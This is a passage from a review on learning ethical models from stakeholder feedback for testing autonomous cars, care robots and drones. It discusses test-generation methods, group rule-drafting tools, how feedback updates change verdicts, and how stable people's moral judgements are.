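The description of a stakeholder's concerns also affects which designs are tested. In another run, a language model had to find a compromise between a policymaker, a utility operator, a community advocate and a market operator, each described by a short list of outcomes. Deleting cost from the utility operator's list shifted the tests towards designs with much higher cost and more coverage. If an organiser wrote such a list for the rural households without asking them, an omission could shift the tests just as far.

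### How good were the tests?

Parashar and colleagues reported that SEED-SET found up to twice as many optimal test candidates as the baselines and covered 1.25 times as much of large search spaces. They ran each experiment from five random starting points. The baselines included random choice, a single Gaussian process that predicted judgements directly from scenarios, and two active-learning methods that learn a boundary between preferred and rejected options. On a small network with five connection points, the single Gaussian process beat random choice but not SEED-SET. On the 30-point network it failed, probably because it had to learn a person's values from 40 numbers instead of four.

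The team also tried leaving out parts of the formula, in a problem about a firefighting drone. Predicted value alone did better than the two information terms alone, and all three together did best, by a modest margin.

"Optimal" here means a high score on a formula like the one for the grid, so the main result is that SEED-SET finds scenarios the judge likes. This does not show how accurately h would predict the judge's next answer, which matters more to anyone who wants a faithful ethical model. The two boundary-learning methods are designed for accurate prediction, as Parashar and colleagues point out, so their poor results partly reflect a different purpose. Coverage, measured by how widely the scenarios spread, should also be interpreted with care. In the drone problem, 21 of the 30 numbers in a scenario had no effect on the outcomes, so varying them would not give a person more varied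 examples to judge.

The judge in these experiments was GPT-4o, a language model that received only the outcome numbers, and no human subjects took part. Whether a language model's answers can represent anybody's is a separate question. The scoring formula also only approximated the judge. The instructions for the grid were to compare coverage first and to consider cost only if the two coverage figures were within 0.5 of each other. If Rural's cost rose to 6, its score would fall to 3 and Cheap would score higher, but a judge following the instructions would still pick Rural. Parashar and colleagues compared the formula with a ranking built from the language model's own choices and found that the trends roughly matched.

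In the drone problem, the drone either sprays retardant on a burning building or keeps exploring. GPT-4o's instructions were to prefer scenarios with more chemical damage and a higher risk of spread, since harder scenarios make better tests. "Preferred" therefore meant worse, so the same method can be used to find bad outcomes if the question is "Which of these is worse?", which is probably the more useful question for a bystander.

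The most serious limit for less powerful stakeholders is that somebody must list every relevant outcome in advance. Like the weighted sums for cars, h leaves out any harm that is not listed. The drone problem has three outcomes: chemical damage, fire damage, and a spread factor based on the distances between buildings. None of these would change if a resident could not leave a burning building without help. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete list can make the testing inaccurate. People therefore have to be asked an open question about missing concerns, like the one Gros and colleagues put to their participants, before they make the comparisons.

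### When random questions do as well

SEED-SET also assumes that people answer truthfully and that their values stay fixed during the test. Keswani and colleagues tested how active learning performs when such assumptions fail. For each set-up, they simulated 50 people with known values, who each weighed 3 to 15 features and answered 5 to 50 comparisons. One active method picked the pair that was hardest to separate under its current model. The other, a Bayesian method, picked the pair whose answer was expected to give the most information, much as SEED-SET's information terms do. The baseline picked pairs at random.

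Some of the simulated people changed their minds partway through, for instance from weighing every feature to caring about only one. The wheelchair user might do this if she realised after twenty scenes that she minded only how close the car came. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered well, and in the cases that the paper describes it overtook random questions within about 10 to 20 comparisons of the change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. They had selected their earlier questions to refine an estimate of the person's old values, and the answers kept influencing which questions came next.

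Active learning also lost its advantage over random questions when the algorithm assumed the wrong kind of reasoning. Most such algorithms assume that people add up a weight for each feature. But a person may follow a rule, such as giving priority to anyone under 50, or may count dependants more heavily when the patient is young. They may also care about a feature that the questions leave out, as with the unlisted harm. The advantage shrank as the mismatch between the assumed and actual reasoning grew.

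When people had steady values but made mistakes on close options, the Bayesian method still beat random questions, but active learning gave almost no benefit when the values themselves varied from one question to the next. SEED-SET's formula for noisy answers describes people with steady values who make occasional mistakes, so it covers the case that active learning already handles fairly well.

These simulations model people with fairly simple values, so they show when active learning could fail but not how often it fails with real participants. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to early answers if there is reason to expect that a person will change their mind. A simple precaution would be to mix some random questions in with the chosen ones and repeat two or three early questions at the end. This would take a little more of the person's time but give some warning if the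 model had learned values they no longer hold.

### Examples for a group that is writing its own rules

In SEED-SET, a program asks one person questions. Two other tools let a group write a rule together and use examples to find its flaws. These rules govern students and chatbots, not cars, but like the people who wrote SLEEC rules, the groups could not foresee every situation their wording would cover.

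Kuo, Chen and colleagues built a website for drafting policies (*PolicyCraft*, 2024). A user who doubts a policy adds a concrete case and answers whether the policy as written would allow it and whether it should be allowed. Other users vote on whether it should be allowed, and they see each other's votes only after casting their own. If the majority vote conflicts with the policy, the site displays an alert suggesting an edit. If most people are unsure, no alert appears, because the group needs to discuss the case before changing any wording. Asking the two questions separately helps a group tell whether it disagrees about the policy's wording or about the case itself.

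The researchers tested the site for three days in two university classes, where students drafted rules on using generative AI in their coursework. A randomly chosen half of each class used the full site, and the other half used a version without the case features or the built-in AI assistants. One draft allowed students to brainstorm with AI as long as the ideas ultimately came from the students. Someone added a case that the draft would forbid but that they thought should be allowed. Others agreed, the alert appeared, and a student rewrote the policy. After more changes, it won majority support.

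| | Class 1, with cases | Class 1, without | Class 2, with cases | Class 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 22 | 12 | 14 |
| Policies written | 19 | 31 | 11 | 19 |
| Policies with majority support | 14 (74%) | 7 (23%) | 8 (73%) | 7 (37%) |
| Average entropy of votes | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Entropy measures how divided a vote is, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. Students with the full site were also more likely to base an edit on a case that someone else had shared (32% of edits and new policies, against 19%), and they found it easier to understand why people disagreed. In the second class, however, the two groups produced almost the same number of well-supported policies. The percentages differ mostly because the group without cases wrote twelve policies that lacked majority support, while the other group wrote three.

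Students from outside the classes, who did not know which policies came from which version, rated the two sets about equally. Some found the policies written with cases clearer, and others found them too detailed to keep track of. So the study is good evidence that cases help participants agree, but weaker evidence that they produce better rules for people outside the group, who usually include bystanders. The alert also depends on a majority, so it would not go off if nineteen users were content with a case and the only wheelchair user was not. Kuo and colleagues say that the tool cannot overcome differences in power by itself, and that in a hierarchy the leaders may still have to approve the result.

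*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) goes further and has language models invent the cases. Botender lets members of a server on the chat platform Discord design a bot by writing a trigger ("whenever someone asks about...") and an action. It then checks these instructions for three common faults: ambiguous phrases, wording that is too narrow, and side effects on the community. For each fault, one language model finds a suspicious phrase and another writes a message that might expose the fault. The bot replies to the message, and a third model checks whether the reply shows the problem. Finally, Botender selects five cases for the members to consider.

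The same approach would suit the wheelchair user's rule, which keeps a car in its lane when an ambulance approaches and there is a pedestrian on the pavement. "Pedestrian" is ambiguous because it might not include somebody in a wheelchair. "On the pavement" is too narrow if she is waiting on the slope of a dropped kerb. On a busy shopping street there is always somebody on the pavement, so the ambulance might never get through. She may not have thought of that last case, and it could well change her mind about the rule.

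To test the generated cases, Kuo and colleagues recruited 90 people with experience of online groups. Each person reviewed one of nine sets of bot instructions with five of Botender's cases and five ordinary test cases, without knowing which was which. Most said that Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the instructions. Botender's cases seem to work best as a set, since ratings of single cases differed less. Its cases averaged 4.1 for revealing room for improvement and 3.9 for showing where people might disagree, compared with 3.5 and 3.2 for the ordinary cases.

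The team then gave Botender to 31 people on six Discord servers for five days. The participants made 137 proposals, saved 800 cases and put 69 bot tasks into use. They agreed strongly that the bots suited their communities (6.1 out of 7). But each participant received $100 and had to create or edit a proposal every day, and the study had no comparison group working without the generated cases. Other server members did not help design the bots. On the largest server, six people designed the bot for a community of 429.

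People may not look at invented cases unless the tool shows them automatically. PolicyCraft had optional AI assistants that could suggest cases and wording, but the 32 students who had them used them only 26 times in three days. Some preferred cases from their own lives and found the generated ones repetitive. Botender shows generated cases automatically and requires a vote on at least one case before anyone can save an edit. It also reruns the saved cases after every edit, so members can see whether the new wording has brought back an old fault. Stakeholders who object to a system's verdicts would also want to see whether a later change has brought those verdicts back.

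### What the person sees

Botender's cases are easy to understand because a chat message and a reply look the same in a test as they do in real life. A test of a car or a care robot has to show what happened in some other way, and the format affects who can follow it.

A table of numbers, as in the kidney example, makes two options easy to compare, but "clearance 0.4 m" will mean little to many people. A plain-language trace might read: "The car drove onto the pavement at walking pace and stopped 40 centimetres from your front wheels. The ambulance got past." A screen reader can read this aloud, a translator can translate it, and a support worker can go through it slowly with someone who has a learning disability. But whoever writes the trace chooses the words, and people would judge "stopped safely" differently from "stopped just short of you".

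Video conveys speed and distance without such wording, but the camera position affects whose problem people see. A view through the windscreen shows the driver's problem, and a view from seated height on the pavement shows the wheelchair user's. A blind stakeholder would need an audio description, which would again have to be worded. A simulation could let people replay the scene, change the viewpoint or move the pedestrian and watch what the car does, but it requires equipment, time and some confidence with computers.

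Organisers could show a few scenes as both text and video and compare the verdicts. If a wheelchair user accepts a car's behaviour in the text but rejects it in the video, one format probably leaves out something that matters to her, and it is worth finding out what before adding either verdict to the model.

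## How does feedback change the learned model?

When a wheelchair user rejects a verdict, somebody has to turn her objection into a change in the ethical model. The change will also affect scenes she has never seen, because the model must cover scenes nobody has judged if it is to test anything new. A good update corrects the verdict she rejected and keeps the verdicts she would still accept. Even in a model with only three numbers, correcting one verdict can wrongly change others.

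### What an update can change

What an update changes depends on which of the three templates proposed by Akintunde and colleagues the model uses. If the model assigns a value to each kind of action, an update changes those values. If it assigns values to consequences, an update can change how much each party's harm counts, or how the model measures that harm. If it compares the car with an exemplary driver, an update adds or rewrites an entry in the record of that driver's conduct. Under all three, an update could also change the tolerance, ε.

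For the ambulance scene, Akintunde and colleagues assigned −1 to blocking the ambulance, −0.5 to damaging a car and −2 to hitting a person. They expected that a realistic scale would often need to be more complex, for example with several dimensions. Under the first template, the car passes if its action's value is at most ε below the ideal action's value.

Suppose the car can let the ambulance through only by scraping a parked car. Scraping it is the ideal action, with a value of −0.5. Blocking the ambulance has a value of −1, so it falls short of the ideal by −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5 and fails under any tolerance below 0.5. If a pedestrian is standing in the only gap, blocking is the ideal action and the shortfall is zero.

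### One objection and two repairs

The rest of this example is an invented illustration built on those values. The parked vehicle turns out to be the wheelchair user's own van, which has a ramp and hand controls. The car blocks the ambulance to avoid scraping it, and the oracle fails the car. She rejects the verdict. A damaged ramp could keep her at home for weeks while she waits for a specialist repair, so she thinks the car was right to stay where it was. (The patient in the ambulance may disagree, and a later section deals with such conflicts.)

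Her objection amounts to a pairwise comparison in which blocking beats damaging the van. A common way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which uses a logistic formula:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B))

Here v_A and v_B are the values of the two actions, and the probability depends on the difference between them, much as in SEED-SET. With the original values, v_A − v_B is −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5, so the model gives her answer a probability of 0.38, which is 0.62 short of certainty. A standard update multiplies this shortfall by a *learning rate*, which sets the size of the step, then adds the result to the value of the preferred action and subtracts it from the other. At a learning rate of 1, the value of blocking rises from −1 to about −0.38, and the value of damaging a car falls from −0.5 to about −1.12.

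The update removes the verdict she rejected, but it applies to every vehicle because the model has only one value for damaging a vehicle. The oracle now passes any car that blocks an ambulance to protect a parked car. It also fails a car that scrapes an ordinary hatchback to let the ambulance by, because that action now misses the ideal by 0.74. A car trained on this model would learn to block ambulances. A smaller learning rate would make the same change more slowly.

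The alternative is to add a feature, "adapted van", with a weight that starts at zero. The value of damaging a vehicle is −0.5 for an ordinary car and −0.5 plus the new weight for an adapted van. If her answer updates only the new weight, that weight falls to −0.62 and the other weights don't change.

| Action | Original value | After changing the two old values | After adding "adapted van" |
|---|---|---|---|
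| Blocking the ambulance | −1 | −0.38 | −1 |
| Damaging an ordinary car | −0.5 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| Damaging an adapted van | −0.5 | −1.12 | −1.12 |
| Hitting a person | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A car that blocks the ambulance to spare her van now passes, but one that blocks it to spare a hatchback still fails. Adding the feature is enough only if the old weights stay fixed or she gives a second answer about an ordinary car. Otherwise, the algorithm would update all the weights together, and the values for blocking and for ordinary damage would move just as far as before. The repair is also slightly weak because a car that scrapes her van misses the ideal by only 0.12, so it would pass too if the tolerance were, say, 0.2.

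Raising the tolerance ε to 0.5 would be a worse repair. It would remove the verdict she rejected, but it would also make it acceptable for any car to block an ambulance to protect the paint on a stranger's car.

Using an exemplary driver does not avoid the problem either. Engineers could keep the existing entry in which the driver scrapes an ordinary car and add one in which the driver waits beside an adapted van. But if the distance measure ignores vehicle type, it treats the two situations as the same. A car that waited for ordinary cars and scraped adapted vans would then match both entries and pass.

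So some feedback requires a new category, because adjusting the existing weights cannot express it. A simple test would be to ask the person objecting, "Would you say the same if it were an ordinary car?" If she says yes, the weight is wrong. If she says no, she can be asked what makes the difference. Her answer may show that "adapted van" is too narrow a category, because she cares about losing a vehicle that she depends on and cannot quickly replace. The car would then need some way to recognise such a vehicle. People writing SLEEC rules met the same difficulty when the robot had no measure for what they wanted to say. A neural network can form categories that nobody has named, but only from information in its input and usually only after many examples, whereas one person's objection is a single example.

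### Learning from ethicists and from the public

An older approach to learning an ethical model relied on ethicists. Anderson and Anderson (2018) argued in *GenEth* that a consensus of ethicists should determine the principles that guide autonomous systems, and that such a consensus is likely in many areas where people will use these systems. Ethicists work through particular dilemmas in a dialogue with a program, also called GenEth. The program then uses inductive logic programming to search for a general logical rule that fits all the cases.

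When a new case breaks the rule, the program has to look for another. If two cases have the same description but the ethicists judge them differently, no rule can fit both, and somebody has to describe the cases more fully. This is an advantage over the numerical update, because the clash between the van and the hatchback would show up as a contradiction, whereas the logistic formula turns it into a compromise that people may not notice.

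*GenEth* describes an "Ethical Turing Test", which checks the principles by comparing the judgements they produce with those of ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. This is good evidence that the program captured ethicists' views, but it doesn't show whether a person with an adapted van would agree. If none of the ethicists knows how long a ramp takes to repair, their consensus will not take that into account.

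Three recent projects took judgements from other sources or changed the model in other ways. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, fitted weights to choices made by members of a university. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a driving policy on comparisons. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* presents a system that lets developers revise written rules while a robot is running.

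| | Weights fitted to choices | Policy trained on comparisons | Rules revised at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | 87 people from a Dutch campus, mostly students | Two people from a college population, with no training in ethics | Four academics who had published on SLEEC rules |
| What they judged | 24 choices each, 2,088 in all | Pairs of driving outcomes from 200 scenarios; number of pairs not reported | Nine rules for a care robot |
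| What the researchers measured | How often the weights predicted choices left out of the fitting | How often the policy took the action that a utilitarian codebook prescribed | Whether the software selected the response that the rules required |
| Result | 63.8% | 42.5% with human feedback, up to 90.3% without it | 750 out of 750 simulated cases |

The results can't be used to rank the methods, because each has a different standard of success. Only the first figure measures whether a model learned the judgements people gave it.

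### Fitting weights to choices

In each question, Gros and colleagues described two possible outcomes of a car's action and asked the participant to choose one or have the car take no action. The outcomes differed in six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, how responsible the victim was for the danger, how much of their life the victim had already lived, whether the car broke the law, and environmental harm. The team estimated a weight for each level of each attribute with a multinomial logit model, which extends the logistic formula to more than two options.

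A stakeholder who thinks a prediction is wrong can point to the weight she disputes. In scenes without serious injury, for example, a minor traffic offence had a weight of −0.58 and high environmental harm had −1.00. If two options differ only in that one involves the offence and the other the environmental harm, the formula gives a 60% chance that the participant will choose the offence.

However, she would find the model hard to change. The obvious update is to add her answers to the data and fit the weights again, but her 24 choices would make up only about 1% of the total. A single answer about the van overturned the three-number model, whereas all of one person's answers would barely change the weights here. This protects the model against a careless participant, but it gives a wheelchair user no more protection than anyone else.

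Her answers also could not add a weight for an attribute that the model lacked. Gros and colleagues had included perceived vulnerability, such as disability, in a longer list of attributes but left it out of the experiment. They say they kept the five attributes that people had consistently ranked as most relevant and added environmental harm. Yet vulnerability had ranked third in the life-threatening scenes of their previous study. Only 19% of participants said that the six attributes completely defined the decision, while 33% said they did not and 48% said "maybe". In their comments, some participants asked for attributes that the team had removed for simplicity, such as social status and damage to the car.

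Participants' choices have no effect on another part of the model. Before it applies any weights, the model sorts outcomes into two groups, one for no harm or minor injury and one for serious injury or death. If the two options fall into different groups, the model automatically chooses the less harmful one. The rule seems sensible, and the team based it on how people had behaved in a pilot study, but the participants never tested it because every question kept both options in the same group.

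The 63.8% accuracy is for choices between two actions, where guessing would score 50%. Agreement among participants was low (0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so no single set of weights could have predicted everyone's choices. Many of the estimated weights were also hard to separate from one another. The team found 13 pairs with correlations stronger than 0.8 in the model for serious harm and 30 in the other model, and simplified both models from more than 20 parameters to about 14. When two weights are this closely correlated, a complaint about one may concern the other, and changing only one by hand could make the model worse. Gros and colleagues propose a continuing loop in which stakeholders refine the function, but these weights come from a single round of choices.

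### Training the driving itself

Mbrice and colleagues used the logistic formula to train the car's behaviour, whereas Akintunde and colleagues would use feedback to correct the oracle. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a reward model first learns from people's comparisons to score actions. A second program, the policy, then learns by trial and error to choose actions that score well. In Mbrice and colleagues' system, the reward model supplied 70% of the policy's reward and fixed safety terms supplied the rest. In each scenario, braking could not prevent a crash, and the policy had to hold its course, swerve left or swerve right.

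Mbrice and colleagues compared the policy with a codebook whose utilitarian rule picks the action that injures the fewest pedestrians. With human feedback, the policy matched the codebook in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Without feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They concluded that their raters had rewarded self-sacrifice instead of the fewest casualties, and that the policy had learned this preference faithfully.

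The evidence that the model learned faithfully from the raters is weak. The paper does not report how well the reward model predicted comparisons outside its training data, which would be the direct test. The policy did swerve right, but it never swerved left, even though left was the codebook's answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice or for doing nothing would not obviously explain this difference. The paper also describes the reward model as overfitting to noise in the human preferences, which is hard to reconcile with faithful learning. The contrast between the two scores is uncertain too. No whole number of scenarios out of 40 gives 90.3%, so that peak probably comes from a different measurement. There were also only two raters, which Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge as a serious limit.

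If the raters in the experiment really did disagree with the codebook, a policy that learned from them should have scored lower against it. A lower score shows that an update was bad only if someone has already decided that the codebook is right. This decision is crucial for less powerful stakeholders, because a developer who treats the codebook as the ground truth will record every successful correction as a loss of accuracy.

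### Revising rules while the system runs

Feedback changes fitted weights only when someone refits them, and a trained policy only when someone retrains it. Written rules can change faster. In the run-time enforcement system, a separate program holds the SLEEC rules, monitors the robot's surroundings and overrides its plans when a rule applies. Developers can revise, check and upload a rule without altering the rest of the robot's software. In tests, enforcement added an average delay of 76 milliseconds.

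The nine rules were for a robot that helps patients with diabetes follow a diet and exercise programme in a rehabilitation centre. The four experts commented on the rules in interviews, and the researchers revised them between interviews. For instance, the rule for starting a training session originally had a clause about physical discomfort. After two of the experts suggested changes, the researchers replaced this with a clause about a patient who wants the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm. The robot now has to ask her whether it may leave the door open.

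Patients might have found other problems. During training, if a patient is not exercising, the robot shows her the next exercise after a minute's rest. There are three exceptions, in this order:

- if she did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages her;
- if it has already encouraged her, it asks her on its screen how she wants to go on;
- if the exercises have caused her a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

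In this system, an exception counts only if all the exceptions before it also hold. So if a patient completes every repetition and then feels a sharp pain in her knee, the robot will still show her the next exercise a minute later. The researchers chose the order to avoid needless interruptions, and say the robot's main software should handle severe problems. A patient with a sore knee could reasonably want a different rule. The 750 successful tests would not have revealed this issue, because the researchers derived the expected responses from the same rules.

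Adding a separate rule that suspends the session whenever exercise causes a physical problem would not be enough. The developers would also have to limit the old rule, because it would still apply to the patient with the sore knee and require the robot to show the next exercise. The check before uploading can detect this conflict only if the developers have stated that the two responses are incompatible, as they did for opening and closing the door.

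Numbers in a rule-like layer are just as easy to change. The supervisory layer in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* assumes that a cyclist will tolerate a car within eight metres for five seconds. A cyclist who finds even two seconds too long could ask for a lower threshold, and nobody would have to retrain the car. But the researchers have not yet asked any stakeholders to correct the thresholds. In their one simulated scene, the driver's lost time prompted the car to overtake.

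Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that systems keep revising their models of people's ethical preferences while they operate, within limits set by law and safety. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation rules would stay fixed, but the acceptable disturbance to wildlife could vary with the season, and the acceptable intrusion on privacy could depend on how close the drone is to people's homes. This is a position paper, with no participants and no working system. It leaves open how a system could learn from feedback without letting people manipulate it, and how it should account for affected people who cannot take part.

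### Checking an update

Whatever the method, the developer should run the updated model on every case that any stakeholder has already judged, and list the verdicts that have changed. In the van example, the first repair would put this on the list: "The car blocked an ambulance to avoid scraping an ordinary car. This used to fail and now passes." The wheelchair user could then see that she had not meant that. Botender similarly reruns a group's saved cases after each edit. A person has to review the changed verdicts because some will be improvements.

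Old cases cannot reveal a side effect in a situation that nobody has judged. One remedy is to vary the disputed scene one detail at a time, replacing the van with a taxi, a delivery van or a hatchback, and see where the verdict changes. Another is to check every comparison that involves a value the update has changed. The first repair narrowed the gap between damaging a car and hitting a person from 1.5 to 0.88, although the wheelchair user had said nothing about hitting people. If she gave the same answer about her van seven times, and the algorithm updated the two old values each time, the model would rate damaging any car as worse than hitting a person. With the second repair, four repetitions would make it rate damaging an adapted van as worse than hitting a person. She said which of two actions was better but not by how much, and each repetition widens the gap between the two. Training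 on the old comparisons together with the new one would help to prevent this if the old ones include some between vehicles and people.

It helps to count how often a trained policy takes each action before and after the update. In the experiment by Mbrice and colleagues, this count revealed the missing left turns, which the accuracy figure alone would not have shown.

All this should happen before the next round of testing, because the ethical model also guides the search for test cases in the loop that Akintunde and colleagues propose. After the first repair, the generator would search for cases where a car scrapes another vehicle to let an ambulance through. It would no longer count it as a violation when a car blocks an ambulance to protect another car, though that was one of the faults the tests were meant to find.

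The person who objected should see what her objection changed. If it changed an oracle, she can look at the original scene with its new verdict, along with a similar scene whose verdict changed and one whose verdict did not. If it changed a policy, she needs to see how the vehicle now drives, because the reward model may favour the action she wanted while the policy still fails to choose it. Mbrice and colleagues do not report showing their two raters how the trained policy behaved. Showing them would have been a simple way to find out whether they had wanted self-sacrifice at all.

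A patient could see a care robot follow a revised rule during the same visit, but a mistaken rule would take effect just as quickly. The developer therefore needs to keep the previous version and be able to restore it. The patient may also change her mind once she sees who is worse off, such as someone in an ambulance who has to wait while the car spares her van. Autili and colleagues call for a record of the preferences, constraints and circumstances behind each change a running system makes. With this record, the patient could check a year later whether somebody else's correction had undone hers.

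## Are people's judgements steady and complete enough to learn from?

Most of the learned models described so far assume that a person has a fixed scale of values and that each answer reveals a little of it. The logistic formula allows for an occasional inconsistent answer, but treats it as random error around fixed values. If the wheelchair user's values shift between Monday and Thursday, or if her answers leave out something she cares about, the model will misrepresent her however carefully the developer fits it.

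Much of the evidence on this comes from researchers at Duke University, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere who ask members of the public which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney.

### Asking the same question again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments with up to ten sessions of 60 questions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once per session in the first experiment and twice in the second. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their features each time so that people would be less likely to recognise them. They recruited 30 people for the first experiment and 82 for the second. They analysed only those who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 people in the first experiment and 52 in the second.

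Stability here is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that matched that person's more frequent answer, so it cannot fall below 50%. On easy pairs, where almost everyone agreed, average stability was 99% or more. On the hard pairs it was 90% to 95% in the first experiment and 86% to 88% in the second. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second experiment answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

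In one hard pair, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependant and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no elderly dependants and has waited three years. The patients also differ in weight and expected working hours. Participants chose A 53% of the time. This near-even split came mostly from people disagreeing with each other, since average stability on this pair was 86% and random choices would have scored only about 60%.

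If a person gives her usual answer 86% of the time, researchers who question her only once will record the other answer about one time in seven. If they question her on two days, her answers will conflict about one time in four (2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24).

Haste does not seem to be the cause, because on the pair above people took an average of 13.7 seconds to give their less usual answer and 9.1 seconds to give their usual one. Accidental choices probably explain little either. Participants in the second experiment had to confirm each choice, and they changed it at that step on fewer than 2% of the repeated questions. The number of differences between the patients did not matter much either, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five features, as the hard ones did.

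How close the decision was for each person did matter. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights and found that answers to the hard pairs were less stable when the two patients' total scores were closer (the correlation between stability and the gap was 0.43). Their estimates also used the repeated answers, which could have produced part of this link. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of 404 people over three to five sessions, avoided this problem by estimating the weights from the other questions, and found the same pattern. On average, its participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

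This complicates the feedback loop, which deliberately looks for dilemmas, because the answers that best show where a person draws the line are also the ones she is most likely to change.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Models of two sessions from the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 74%. The 80% figure understates how consistent people are, because each single-session model learned from only about 60 answers and so contained more error than the models of different people, which used all of their sessions. Even for simulated people who always followed one rule, the models of two sessions agreed only 88% of the time. The gap between 80% and 88% is therefore a better sign of real inconsistency.

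None of these participants had anything at stake. Boerstler and colleagues think the judgements of doctors or kidney patients might be more or less stable. A wheelchair user who crosses the same road every day might likewise be steadier than a stranger, or might find the choice harder.

### What a weighted sum misses

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States and asked them to choose one patient from each of three pairs and explain their choices. Ten used thresholds or otherwise adjusted the scale of a feature. One counted dependants only as "some" or "none", reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent. A weighted sum cannot express this, since it gives the second dependant as much weight as the first. Others let the importance of one feature depend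 on another, so that a patient's children mattered only if they were young.

A disabled pedestrian could easily reason in the same way. She might not care whether a car passes two or three metres away, but care a great deal whether it passes at one metre or 40 centimetres.

Four participants changed their minds as they talked. One had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then used them in the second comparison as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients. Another participant chose Patient A but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," a doubt that an ordinary survey would not have recorded.

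In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built a model that can learn thresholds of this kind. It transforms each feature by a learned rule, then adds up the results. On the data from Boerstler and colleagues, it predicted about 90% of the answers held back for testing. A plain weighted sum did almost as well, with 90% in the first experiment and 89% in the second.

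The new model's advantage is that it shows more of the reasoning. For one participant, it showed that extra years of life counted only when a patient had no dependants, which the weighted sum did not show. A developer who only wants to predict verdicts on familiar situations could use the simpler model, but a stakeholder checking whether a model represents her needs to see her threshold in it.

### Values that no single case can show

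Some values concern the overall pattern of decisions. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) showed how a learning algorithm can miss such values completely. The following example adapts one from the paper to a care home.

Each morning and each evening, a robot must choose which of two residents to help first. The daughter of one resident mainly wants them to take turns, but she also slightly prefers that her mother go first. When a researcher asks her who should go first in the morning, her wish for equal treatment does not give an answer, because the fair choice depends on who goes first in the evening. So she follows her slight preference and names her mother, and she does the same when asked about the evening. The algorithm learns to put her mother first every time, which by her own values is almost the worst possible rule.

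Flanigan and Si proved that no number of single-case comparisons can reveal how much a person cares about some values, including this kind of equality. This is a serious problem for less powerful groups. The wheelchair user may accept each scene in which she waits a few seconds for a car, but object if she is always the one who waits. Organisers could show her a whole day's traces, with the total waiting time for each kind of road user, and ask about the pattern. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly for their priorities and using the answers to interpret their comparisons, but they have not yet fully worked out the method.

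### Letting people say they cannot decide

A forced choice also hides indecision. Flanigan and Si re-examined the 20 interview transcripts and found at least one sign of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of them. This test is much looser than the one that found six uncertain participants. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) had already reported a small study in which indecision was not equivalent to choosing at random.

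To see what harm forced choices do, Flanigan and Si simulated people with 40 different sets of values and varied how they answered when undecided. The learning algorithm treated all the answers as if they followed the usual formula.

| How undecided people answer | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| By flipping a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| By their most important feature that separates the options | 1.1% | 17% |
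| By choosing whoever is most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are measured as shares of the value at stake in a decision. The learned rules' weights were clearly wrong, yet on average the rules led to decisions nearly as good as possible, though in the worst case they could do real damage.

Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people answer "I can't decide", and programmed the algorithm to use that answer. It is informative because it means the options are close in value or strong considerations conflict. In a setting with a moderate amount of indecision, the error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, on a scale where the maximum is 2. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices under ideal conditions. Discarding the undecided answers gave a larger error, 0.34. Asking the simulated people whether they were torn or indifferent barely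 improved the estimates.

An extra button for indecision could therefore let a care-home resident answer far fewer questions. But Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people may press it to avoid a hard decision. The advantage over ideal forced choices also disappeared when indecision was very frequent.

### Noise, learning or a change of mind

Suppose the wheelchair user answers the same question on eight days and her answers vary. She may have been tired or distracted on some days, she may still have been working out what she thinks, or something may have changed her mind. The invented examples below show how her answers might look in each case.

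| Cause | Her eight answers | What the loop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A A B A A A B A | Keep all the answers and look for her usual one |
| Learning | B A B B A A A A | Give the early answers less weight |
| A change of mind | A A A A B B B B | Replace the old answers and recheck verdicts based on them |

The wrong response can do harm. If the developer averages the answers in the last row, the model will treat her as indifferent, though she never was. If the developer always trusts the latest answer, one she gives on a bad day can override her settled view.

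*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's views repeatedly so that a model reflects deeply held preferences rather than fleeting ones. This helps with noise, but a pattern of choices does not show what caused it. For example, someone who chooses randomly between two options will switch from one to the other exactly once in eight answers about 5% of the time.

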